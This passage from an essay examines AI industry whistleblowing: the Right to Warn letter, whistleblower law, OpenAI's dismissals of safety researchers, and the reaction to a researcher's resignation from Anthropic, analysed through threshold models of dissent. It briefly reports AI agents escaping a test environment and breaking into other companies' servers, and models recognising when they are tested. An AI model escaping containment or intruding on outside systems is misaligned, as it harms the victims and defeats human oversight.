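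Kokotajlo's sacrifice attracted attention, but the contracts probably did more to make OpenAI back down. Anyone could read them and find them unfair, whatever they thought about the dangers of AI. OpenAI also gave up little by backing down. It lost a way of silencing people, which made later warnings easier, but it did not have to delay or change a model.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that the company had also used the agreements to make staff give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards. If so, OpenAI had removed the incentive that worked best in the fraud cases.

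### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. In it, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
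2. They should give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They should let staff raise concerns openly with those bodies and with the public, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
4. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

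OpenAI had announced a new Safety and Security Committee the week before, but it included many of the company's directors, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. The signatories wanted a channel that did not depend on the company's goodwill.

Companies were always likely to resist the last demand most. Saunders, one of the signatories, tried to limit it in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* by separating trade secrets from other confidential information. A trade secret would help another organisation copy the system. Confidential information also includes internal discussions and safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage. The distinction works for a memo about a skipped safety test, but it is harder to apply to a report on how a model broke out of its test environment, which may show both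 that the company was careless and how the model escaped.

Six of the thirteen signers were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while still working for one of the companies. Readers could not judge the anonymous signers' sincerity by what they had visibly risked. Three well-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter, which may have partly made up for the anonymity.

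### The law in late 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier AI companies from retaliating against certain employees who report a "catastrophic" risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the threshold for "catastrophic", which is more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers reports that a company has broken SB 53, and it requires the largest companies to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

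Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of people it protects. The law now covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. It may not protect an engineer on a product team who happens to find a dangerous flaw, and it does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper.

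Congress may also override parts of the law. A House proposal from June and a Senate draft from September would both displace state AI laws (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*; Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither appears to have passed by early December.

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from May 2025, would ban retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with support from both parties, and 22 groups wrote to the chair of the responsible committee to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, shows no action after the bill went to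 that committee on the day it was introduced, and lists only one of the committee's 23 members as a cosponsor.

Its best chance may be the annual defence act, which Congress almost always passes. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to that act with nearly the same protections, extended to contractors. By mid-October the House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress had still not finished it on 17 November, when Tiahrt (2026) urged it to do so in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*. Even if the act passes, negotiators may leave the amendment out.

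The European Union has stronger rules. Its 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects people who reasonably believed that their information was true, overrides contracts that forbid reporting, and requires employers to prove that they dismissed a whistleblower for reasons other than the report. A whistleblower may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. But OpenAI and Anthropic employ most of their researchers in the United States, and a researcher in San Francisco would probably struggle to enforce European rights against an American employer.

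On paper, company policies fill some of the gaps. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, but staff can't tell how well such a policy protects them until the company has to apply it. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers said they had acted within their jobs. Korbak had been dealing with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident. He said he was told that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR.

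In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) treat the firings as proof that self-policing fails. Two days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that commits companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. The three writers help whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, and OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the matter. Colleagues who cannot see that evidence must still decide whether it is safe to talk to an evaluator.

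### Dangers that break no law

The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws deal with illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. American legislators have mostly written these laws after a scandal, to help enforce a particular statute. Under such a law, a judge can ask whether the employee reasonably believed that the company had broken a rule. If there is no rule, the judge has to decide how much danger is too much, which legislators have not done. Employers also object that every argument over strategy could turn into a whistleblower case.

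Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told the government. The employee might have had good evidence of danger but no violation to report.

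Some laws protect people who report dangers that break no law. US government employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, New York gives private employees similar protection, and Grassley's bill would apply this standard to AI companies. A 1998 British law protects workers, including Google DeepMind's staff in London, who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not it is legal. The European rules cover some of these dangers indirectly. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk can itself be a breach.

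Even the broader American standard leaves much out. The government fired Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, in 2004 after she warned publicly that the force was understaffed. A federal appeals court held that judges in such cases should consider how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm is. Chambers got her job back in 2011. An engineer who finds that a released model will explain how to make a nerve agent would probably meet that test. A researcher who believes that AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone within a decade probably would not, because the researcher cannot say which system will do it or how.

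### What AI insiders have disclosed

The best-known disclosures mix facts that outsiders could check with judgements that they could not.

| Disclosure | What outsiders could check | What rested on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | The contracts | Very little |
| Kokotajlo on Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India, 2024 | Whether a joint safety board had approved the test | How much the lapse mattered |
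| Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI, 2024 | Whether Leike's team got the computing power it had been promised | Whether OpenAI put products before safety |
| William Saunders's Senate testimony, 2024 | Whether weak security would have let engineers steal GPT-4 | How soon AI might match human abilities |
| Zoë Hitzig on OpenAI's advertising, 2026 | The advertising plans | Whether they would lead to manipulation |
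| David Robinson on OpenAI's launches, 2026 | The dates of the launches | Whether the company took enough care |

Microsoft first disputed Kokotajlo's claim about India, then confirmed that the test had gone ahead without the board's approval. Because the claim could be checked, people could accept it without trusting his views on the future of AI.

The exit agreements are the only substantial set of documents to have reached the public, and they dealt with employment terms. AI insiders have released nothing about the dangers of the models that compares with the tobacco papers or Haugen's files. Much of what they have offered is prediction. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, for example, Saunders drew on three years at OpenAI to warn that nobody yet knows how to control systems smarter than the people supervising them. Someone with that experience is worth listening to, but colleagues with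 the same experience disagree, and how much someone sacrificed to speak does not show which of them is right.

Documents are scarce partly because the feared harm lies mostly in the future, so there are no records of it. Another reason is that some insiders believe publication would be dangerous, because a rival or a hostile government could use technical details. The letter's signatories accepted limits to protect trade secrets while asking for more freedom to speak.

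A leak from an AI company would also have fewer public denials to contradict. The tobacco papers were so damaging because executives had publicly denied what their own lawyers and scientists had written in private. The heads of AI companies have said openly that their technology could cause human extinction, so a leaked memo repeating this would surprise few people. Leaked documents would do more damage if they showed that a company had broken a specific promise, such as a commitment to test a model before release or to report incidents promptly.

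Incidents of that sort occurred in 2026, but the employees who knew about them did not make them public. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it. Koch lists later cases involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites, and says that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. The victims had server logs and could report what had happened without risking a career. In the fraud study, too, outsiders first exposed most of the cases that companies had not revealed themselves.

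Outside investigators still need people inside to explain what the logs mean. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, and talking to METR was part of Korbak's job. If the remaining staff conclude from the dismissals that even authorised conversations are risky, investigators will probably learn less next time.

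## Hidden doubts and sudden waves of dissent

From outside, employees who keep quiet because speaking up is dangerous look the same as employees who are content. An organisation can therefore appear united for years and then split within weeks, even if hardly anyone has changed their mind. Social scientists worked out how this happens by studying riots and revolutions, and their best-known case is the Leipzig demonstrations of 1989. In September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and colleagues publicly agreed with him, it looked as if the same thing might be happening inside an AI company.

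### Private and public preferences

In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference, the view they would give if the answer had no consequences for them, from their public preference, the view they actually give. Preference falsification means giving a view that differs from one's private preference because of social pressure. If most people do this, a government that nearly everyone dislikes can look popular, and each person who dislikes it may feel almost alone.

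Pretending is unpleasant, especially for people with strong views. Speaking out is dangerous, but less so in company, because the police cannot arrest everybody. In a simplified version of Kuran's model, *D* is the discomfort of pretending, *P* is the penalty for speaking out alone and *s* is the share of the group already speaking out. If the penalty shrinks in proportion as others join, a person speaks when

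*D* > *P*(1 − *s*)

which is the same as

*s* > 1 − *D*/*P*

The right-hand side is the person's threshold, the share of others who must act before the person will. Someone with a *D* of 4 and a *P* of 10 waits until 60% of the group have spoken. If a new scandal raises *D* to 5, the threshold falls to 50%. It also falls to 50% if the government starts to look weak and *P* drops to 8. In both cases the person stays silent, so nobody notices the change.

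### One person's threshold

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already shown how much can depend on one such change in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and the cascade continues until all 100 are rioting.

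If the person with threshold 1 instead has a threshold of 2, and the other 99 stay the same, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, and the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51. A reporter would describe a violent mob in the first square and a lone vandal among peaceful citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

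The result also holds if the thresholds follow a bell curve. Suppose their average is 25. About four people act if the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the thresholds are, is 12, but nearly everyone acts if it is 13. Granovetter put the jump at about 12.2. Because the average is the same on both sides of the jump, an observer could not predict the outcome from a survey of people's average discontent.

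Kuran concluded that revolutions will go on surprising people. Thresholds depend on private feelings that people have reasons to hide, and some people probably don't know their own threshold until they see a crowd protesting. An obvious objection is that the theory is hard to refute, because it can explain any outcome afterwards but none beforehand. It does imply that participants should be as surprised as experts, and in East Germany they were. A few months after the revolution, pollsters asked East Germans whether they had expected it a year earlier. Only 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

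### The Leipzig demonstrations

In Leipzig, a city of about half a million people, demonstrators gathered on Mondays after prayers for peace at St Nicholas Church. Everyone knew the time and place, so the protests needed little organising. The crowds clearly grew, although nobody counted them properly and estimates for the largest differ by 100,000 or more.

| Monday in 1989 | Approximate crowd | What happened around that date |
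|---|---|---|
| 25 September | 6,000 | Thousands were leaving through Hungary |
| 2 October | 20,000 | Police used force against some marchers |
| 9 October | 70,000 | Massed security forces did not shoot |
| 16 October | 120,000 | Erich Honecker, the country's leader, fell two days later |
| 23 October | 250,000 | The new leader promised reforms |
| 30 October | 300,000 | Protests were spreading in other cities |
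| 6 November | 400,000 | The Berlin Wall opened three days later |

People who marched on 9 October had good reason to fear a massacre. The government had publicly backed the Chinese leadership after soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June, and a Leipzig newspaper had just printed a militia commander's threat to defend socialism with weapons. When the evening ended without shooting, *P* fell for everyone who heard about it, including people who had stayed at home.

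In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1994) focused on what other people learned from the crowds. East Germans knew their own grievances but could not find out from censored newspapers whether others shared them. Turnout at the Monday protests gave them a rough idea. In Lohmann's model, observers discount the people who would have marched anyway, so a thousand ordinary workers reveal far more about public opinion than a thousand known dissidents. Observers then judge the number of ordinary workers against the number they expected.

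This explains why the crowds in Leipzig shrank and grew again. The simplest threshold model does not, because in it people who have joined have no reason to go home. Lohmann counted five cycles of protest between September 1989 and 1991. Once people have learned what they can from a demonstration, or the government has given way on the issue, they have less reason to march again.

The crowds also made widespread opposition common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew of it, everyone knew that everyone knew, and so on. Each resident could have learned from a private poll that most neighbours opposed the government, but not that the neighbours knew it too. A person in a crowd of 70,000 could see that the others also saw how many had come. West German television, which most East Germans could receive, then showed secretly filmed pictures of the march to the rest of the country.

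### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, California time. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dates the announcement to Monday, but the Associated Press report *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) and the software blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) both date it to Tuesday.

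Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months, though some reports implied he had been there for all three years. He had previously worked at OpenAI. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he forfeited them all, but he kept his OpenAI shares.

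He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build AI that improves itself and far exceeds human abilities. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they felt obliged to build such AI first because they believed no rival would be as careful. He added that the people building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private.

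Coxon objected more to the race than to his employer. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would eventually make any company cut corners. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal, who had interviewed him, said on PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that Coxon thought no private company could do this work safely and wanted governments, including the United States and China, to agree on a slowdown. According to Slashdot, he and Anthropic's leaders disagreed about whether such an agreement with China was possible.

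Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied within hours that Coxon was correct, and in the same post estimated the chance of extinction at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to oversee models, said in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were, the more they worried. He blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors for the decision to keep building. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". All three kept their jobs. According to paddo, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

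The audience was far larger than for any earlier resignation. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports 159 million views of Coxon's first post within two days and 41 million of Hubinger's reply. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million for Jan Leike's announcement in 2024 and about 1 million in 48 hours for Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026. X counts views, and one person can account for several, so Coxon may have reached fewer people overnight than the 100 million the Associated Press reported.

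Dozens of people in the industry, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publicly supported Coxon in the following week, according to a CNN report that Slashdot summarised. Far fewer are known to have resigned. David Robinson left OpenAI in October for his own reasons, and it is unclear whether Coxon's example influenced him.

### Why this warning spread

If the September statements were a cascade like the one in Leipzig, people who had kept quiet spoke up because others did. There is some evidence for this. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, describes an internal Anthropic chat in which one employee said Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. About a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google also said that staff had been using encrypted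 chats and private dinners to organise efforts to raise the alarm.

The best-known supporters fit this explanation badly. Hubinger had been giving similar warnings since at least 2022, so his threshold was already close to zero. Aidan Clark, the OpenAI vice-president who wondered whether things were moving too fast, posted hours before Coxon did. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published an essay on the dangers of self-improving AI a few days earlier. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement on pacing. Supporters who had never spoken publicly before would be better evidence, and the dozens CNN mentions may include many of them. Checking this would require comparing what each person said before and after 8 September.

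Lohmann's discounting rule also suggests giving less weight to Hubinger's statement and more to Clark's. Hubinger was certain to agree with Coxon, so his agreement revealed little about how opinion inside the companies was changing. Clark wrote that he was asking himself the question "for the first time", which is informative in the same way as ordinary workers joining the protests in Leipzig.

No change in staff thresholds can explain the size of the audience. Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the industry for other reasons. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% of respondents did not think building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov both found that at least 71% opposed having a data centre nearby. When Geoffrey Hinton resigned in 2023, there was no such hostility to widen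 the audience for a warning. Several trackers date the change to February and March 2026, so Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning. But people who resent their electricity bills do not necessarily fear extinction, and the polls cannot show whether they shared Coxon's posts.

The summer's incidents probably mattered too. Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, had broken into other organisations' systems, so a claim that had sounded like science fiction now resembled reported events. Ramkumar gave this as one reason for the attention, and also pointed out that Coxon had worked at two leading companies and was leaving the industry. Leaving can't have been enough by itself, because Sharma planned to do the same.

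The July statement is a useful comparison because it came after the break-in at Hugging Face and after public opinion had turned. It had over a thousand signatures, some from Anthropic's founders, but Lichtenberg judged that it provoked nothing like the immediate reaction Coxon got from politicians of both American parties. Recent incidents and a hostile public were therefore not enough to produce that reaction. Coxon had a personal story and a much blunter message, senior colleagues confirmed it within hours, and he may also have been lucky.

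Luck has a larger role if the episode was an availability cascade, which Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind. The more often they hear about it, the more plausible they find it and the more they talk about it, so others hear about it more often too. Some join in only because doubting would make them look callous or foolish. Kuran and Sunstein thought something like this happened in the late 1970s at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State with a buried chemical dump, where they believed people were more alarmed than the evidence justified. The process works the same way for true and false warnings, so the number of people who saw Coxon's post is no evidence that he was right.

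Lichtenberg also raises the related idea of an information cascade, in which people sensibly copy others and stop using their own judgement. Suppose each person has a private hint about whether a danger is real, and each hint is right two times out of three. If the first two people announce that the danger is real, a third person whose hint points the other way should still side with them, because two hints outweigh one, and so should everyone after that. A hundred people can then agree on the basis of only two hints. If the danger is imaginary, there is a one-in-nine chance that both hints were wrong.

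Colleagues at an AI company are better placed than this, since they can examine the models and argue with each other for months. But they study the same models and hear the same arguments, so dozens of endorsements contain much less information than dozens of independent judgments would.

### What insiders had hidden

People in the AI industry talked openly about their fear of extinction before September 2026. In 2023 the heads of the largest companies and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence public statement on the subject. Newton recalls that in the same year a New York Times journalist called Anthropic "the white-hot center of AI doomerism". An Anthropic employee who said that AI might kill everyone was repeating what the company's founders had said, which is close to the opposite of preference falsification.

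Coxon accused executives of understating fears they openly acknowledge, and Marks's remark that senior people worried more is consistent with that. But outsiders cannot check what executives say in private, and Coxon had known Anthropic's executives for only four months.

Insiders may have hidden their views about what should be done more than their fears. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, summarised a late November Axios report based on over two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed that the systems inside the companies were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and suspected their leaders of caring too much about winning. Some thought that all training of new models should stop. By then people were stating the danger under their own names, but these sources criticised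 their leaders only anonymously. This suggests that social pressure discouraged people less from expressing fear than from saying that the company should stop. However, some of the sources may have wanted anonymity only because they were discussing unreleased systems.

Pressure can also work in the opposite direction. Where colleagues treat worry about extinction as a sign of seriousness, a researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated may pretend to agree, and Kuran's model applies equally to them. No survey has measured how common this is at Anthropic, but the possibility is a reason to be careful with any statement about what "everyone" there believes, including the one in the company chat.

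The comparison with Leipzig therefore holds only in part. Before the demonstrations, East Germans did not know how many of their neighbours agreed with them, whereas Anthropic's staff already knew a good deal about each other's fears. The people who learned something in September were mostly outsiders. Members of the public who had thought earlier warnings were publicity now saw a man resign over the same concerns and current employees agree with him.

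### The charge of marketing

Many sceptics think outsiders learned no such thing. The simplest version of their argument is that warnings of extinction advertise the product, because they make the technology seem powerful enough to be worth investing in. Ramkumar mentioned a political version from the White House adviser David Sacks, who accuses companies such as Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that they frighten the public to raise money and obtain rules that suit them.

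Coxon's circumstances are a fair answer to the charge in his case. He had no Anthropic shares, and a real slowdown would reduce the value of the OpenAI shares he still held. He had gained fame, which can be worth money, but he said a week later that he did not know what he would do next. Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. His statement is weaker evidence, because nobody was offering him that trade and he kept the shares.

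The charge is harder to dismiss for executives. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, accepts that people can reasonably suspect AI companies of marketing, shifting blame or trying to shape regulation, though he still thinks their warnings deserve attention. A chief executive may be afraid and also find the fear useful when recruiting researchers or talking to senators. Shares in AI companies fell in the days after the September warnings, according to Lennard (2026), a critic of the industry, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Share prices fall for many reasons, but if the warnings were meant as advertising, they do not seem to have attracted investors.

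Lennard's own objection is that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid the harm that AI already does, and that it came just as Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She also names military uses of AI and the wealth of the people who control it. Distraction is a real risk for politicians with limited time. But if Lichtenberg is right that anger about data centres made people more receptive to Coxon, the two causes were helping each other that autumn. A pause in AI development would also slow the construction that local campaigners oppose. The distraction would be more serious if governments adopted rules for hypothetical future systems and then treated the existing complaints as dealt with.

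Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, questions the authority of insiders who warn about AI. He finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation caused such a panic, since the claims date back at least to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He thinks the industry has long promoted the idea that only the gifted people who make AI can understand it, so journalists assume that its makers know best. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who has criticised how journalists covering AI decide who counts as an expert.

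Sacrifice can show that someone is sincere, but it doesn't answer Ball's argument, because sincere people can be wrong. Coxon's report that models now often recognise when somebody is testing them deserves weight, but his work gave him no special knowledge of how governments or armies would respond to a hostile AI.

Ball's suggestion that the story comes from the industry itself is less convincing. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers, many of them outside the large companies. Nolan reports that the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when the question specified that people had lost control of the AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first and cannot be more likely, so the figures are rough impressions. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is probably no more reliable.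 Still, the survey shows that the worry was common among researchers before most of the public had heard of ChatGPT.

### Statements and resignations

Dozens of insiders spoke out in September 2026, many of them saying they feared for everyone's lives, but very few are known to have resigned. The threshold model offers one explanation, which is that speaking out becomes safer when others do it, while resigning mostly does not. Sceptics may instead take the lack of resignations as proof that the insiders were insincere.

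Let *K* stand for what a person loses by acting, no matter how many others do the same. The condition then becomes

*D* > *K* + *P*(1 − *s*)

For a public statement *K* is close to zero. If *D* is 3 and *P* is 4, the person speaks once a quarter of their colleagues have. Someone who resigns loses unvested shares, access to the newest models and a say in how the company uses them, and loses all of it even if a hundred colleagues resign the same day. If *K* is 8 and *D* is still 3, the condition fails even when *s* reaches 1, and no number of other resignations will make that person leave. (*D* is here the discomfort of carrying on with the work, which need not equal the discomfort of keeping silent.)

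Leipzig's marchers had a similar advantage. They could demonstrate on Monday and go back to work on Tuesday, so once the expected shooting had not happened, it was easy to take part again the next week. Marks and Benton could also post in the evening and go to work the next morning.

The penalty for speaking can rise again. After the dismissals at OpenAI in October, employees who believed the three researchers had lost their jobs for raising concerns would have raised their estimate of *P*, whatever the true reason was. The cascade may also have had little room to grow at Anthropic, where agreeing with Coxon meant agreeing with much of what the chief executive said.

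Resignations could spread in the same way only if something reduced *K*. Each departure might reduce it slightly, by leaving worried colleagues with fewer allies and therefore less influence to lose. A rival's offer to hire everyone on the same terms would reduce it far more, but the people who accepted would still be working in the race that Coxon wanted governments to slow.

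## Which defections change an outcome

Most defections change very little. The Russian officials and officers who defected after the invasion of Ukraine did not stop the war. But when the defence minister and a senior general of the Philippines turned against Ferdinand Marcos in February 1986, he fled within three days, ending his twenty years in power. Political scientists have compared hundreds of uprisings and regimes to find out when defections change the outcome. Their results suggest six conditions that an observer can also look for in an AI company.

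### Splits inside the regime

In 1986 the political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter wrote that every transition from authoritarian rule starts, directly or indirectly, with important divisions inside the regime. Case studies from Latin America and Greece, where military rulers had quarrelled over giving up power, supported this claim. But *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes 1999) found that most of the transitions that followed the Soviet collapse did not begin with a split, and that in Africa rulers more often gave way to pressure from below.

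Geddes explains this by what insiders want. Most officers care more about keeping the army united than about governing. In Geddes's illustrative scoring, a minority of officers who want to seize power get 5 if the whole army joins them, 4 if everyone stays in the barracks and −20 if they try it alone. If a quarrel threatens to split the army once it governs, most officers prefer to return to the barracks together, where they keep their ranks and salaries.

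Officers therefore watch each other closely, and a faction that moves first can often get the rest to follow. In 1981 a group of Spanish officers seized the parliament, hoping others would join them. King Juan Carlos telephoned the senior commanders to say he would resist, and the coup collapsed.

Unlike military officers, politicians in a ruling party have no military career to return to if they lose power. A faction that loses a power struggle still does better while its party governs (3 in Geddes's scoring) than when the party is out of office (0), so most members keep quiet and wait to see who wins. In a personal dictatorship, insiders depend on one ruler for their income and often their safety, and they seldom abandon that ruler except in a severe crisis. Among regimes that had ended by 1998, military ones lasted about 9 years on average, personal ones 15 and single-party ones 23.

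Researchers at an AI company, like officers in a military regime, have a profession to go back to, which should make a serious quarrel more dangerous for the leadership. But many also own shares that would lose value if the company fell apart, so, like party politicians, they have a reason to keep quiet. And unlike officers, who return to the barracks together, researchers can leave one at a time, so a company may lose them for years without the quarrel forcing a decision.

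### Resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008) gives the best-known estimate of what defection can do. It compares 323 campaigns that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

They coded defection by the security forces as yes or no. A yes required a large-scale, systematic breakdown in carrying out the regime's orders at any point up to the end of the campaign. A handful of deserters did not count, and neither did ministers or civil servants who changed sides.

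Stephan and Chenoweth estimate that defection multiplied nonviolent campaigns' odds of success, not the probability, by 46. A campaign with a 20% chance of success has odds of 1 to 4, so multiplying them by 46 raises its chance to about 92%. For violent campaigns, the estimated multiplier was only about 2, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

The figure of 46 comes from just 94 campaigns, so I would not put much weight on its exact size.

 

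Security forces defected in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without such defections. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that officials and other civilians sometimes change sides when soldiers do not, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989.

Other researchers have criticised the data. In *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), Anisin added cases missing from the original list, including some from the nineteenth century, and put the success rate of nonviolent campaigns at 48%. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) re-examined Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book and found that it misreported some results and that others changed under modest, reasonable changes to the statistical model. Both criticisms concern whether peaceful movements do better than violent ones, so the finding about defection could still hold. But it comes from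 the same body of work, so it is safer to treat it as a strong association than as a measured effect.

### How armies respond to protest

In *Mass Protests and the Military*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) looked more closely at the moment when a ruler needs the army. They identified 40 uprisings between 1946 and 2014 in which mostly peaceful crowds demanded a change of leader or regime and the police could not contain them. The table shows how often each outcome they list occurred.

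| What the army did | Uprisings | Leader gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to use large-scale force, or backed the protesters | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Seized power itself | 6 | 6 | 1 of the 5 with a rating |
| Attacked the protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 |

Most leaders fell even when the army attacked the crowds. The army's choice was linked to a much larger difference in whether countries were democracies five years later: 80% were where the army held back, compared with 26% where it attacked. The two groups of countries also differed in wealth, history and much else, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the army's choice.

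Armies with a record of torture or killings had more to fear from a new government, and 14 of those 25 attacked, compared with 5 of the other 15. Filling the top ranks with people from the ruler's own ethnic group, sect or region also worked well, and 11 of those 17 armies attacked. Setting up rival forces to watch the army worked less well, and the army defended only 12 of the 28 rulers who tried it.

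Studies disagree about whether such precautions reduce defection. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found more defection under rulers who used a broad set of them. But Peace Science Digest, which summarises peace research, reports that dividing security forces into specialised branches is associated with less defection. In an average country, the likelihood of defection in a given year of a campaign falls from 76% to 14%. These findings may differ partly because "defection" is too broad a term. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, attribute mixed results partly to data that lump different kinds of disloyalty together.

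*Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) offers an explanation that fits several of these findings. Favoured units shoot because they know they would lose everything if the ruler fell, while neglected units have less to lose and may leave. The army then splits, and a civil war becomes more likely than a peaceful transfer of power.

### Five uprisings

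In the Philippines, Marcos had just claimed victory over Corazon Aquino in a fraudulent election when he discovered that a group of officers was planning a coup. Facing arrest, Defence Minister Juan Ponce Enrile and General Fidel Ramos barricaded themselves in two Manila camps with a few hundred soldiers. Marcos could easily have crushed them, but the Catholic archbishop of Manila asked people over the radio to protect the rebels, and hundreds of thousands filled the road outside. Marines sent to attack stopped in front of the crowd, helicopter crews joined the rebels, and the United States withdrew its support for Marcos. Aquino already had a national following and a strong claim to have won the election, so she could take over at once, though she then had to survive several coup attempts.

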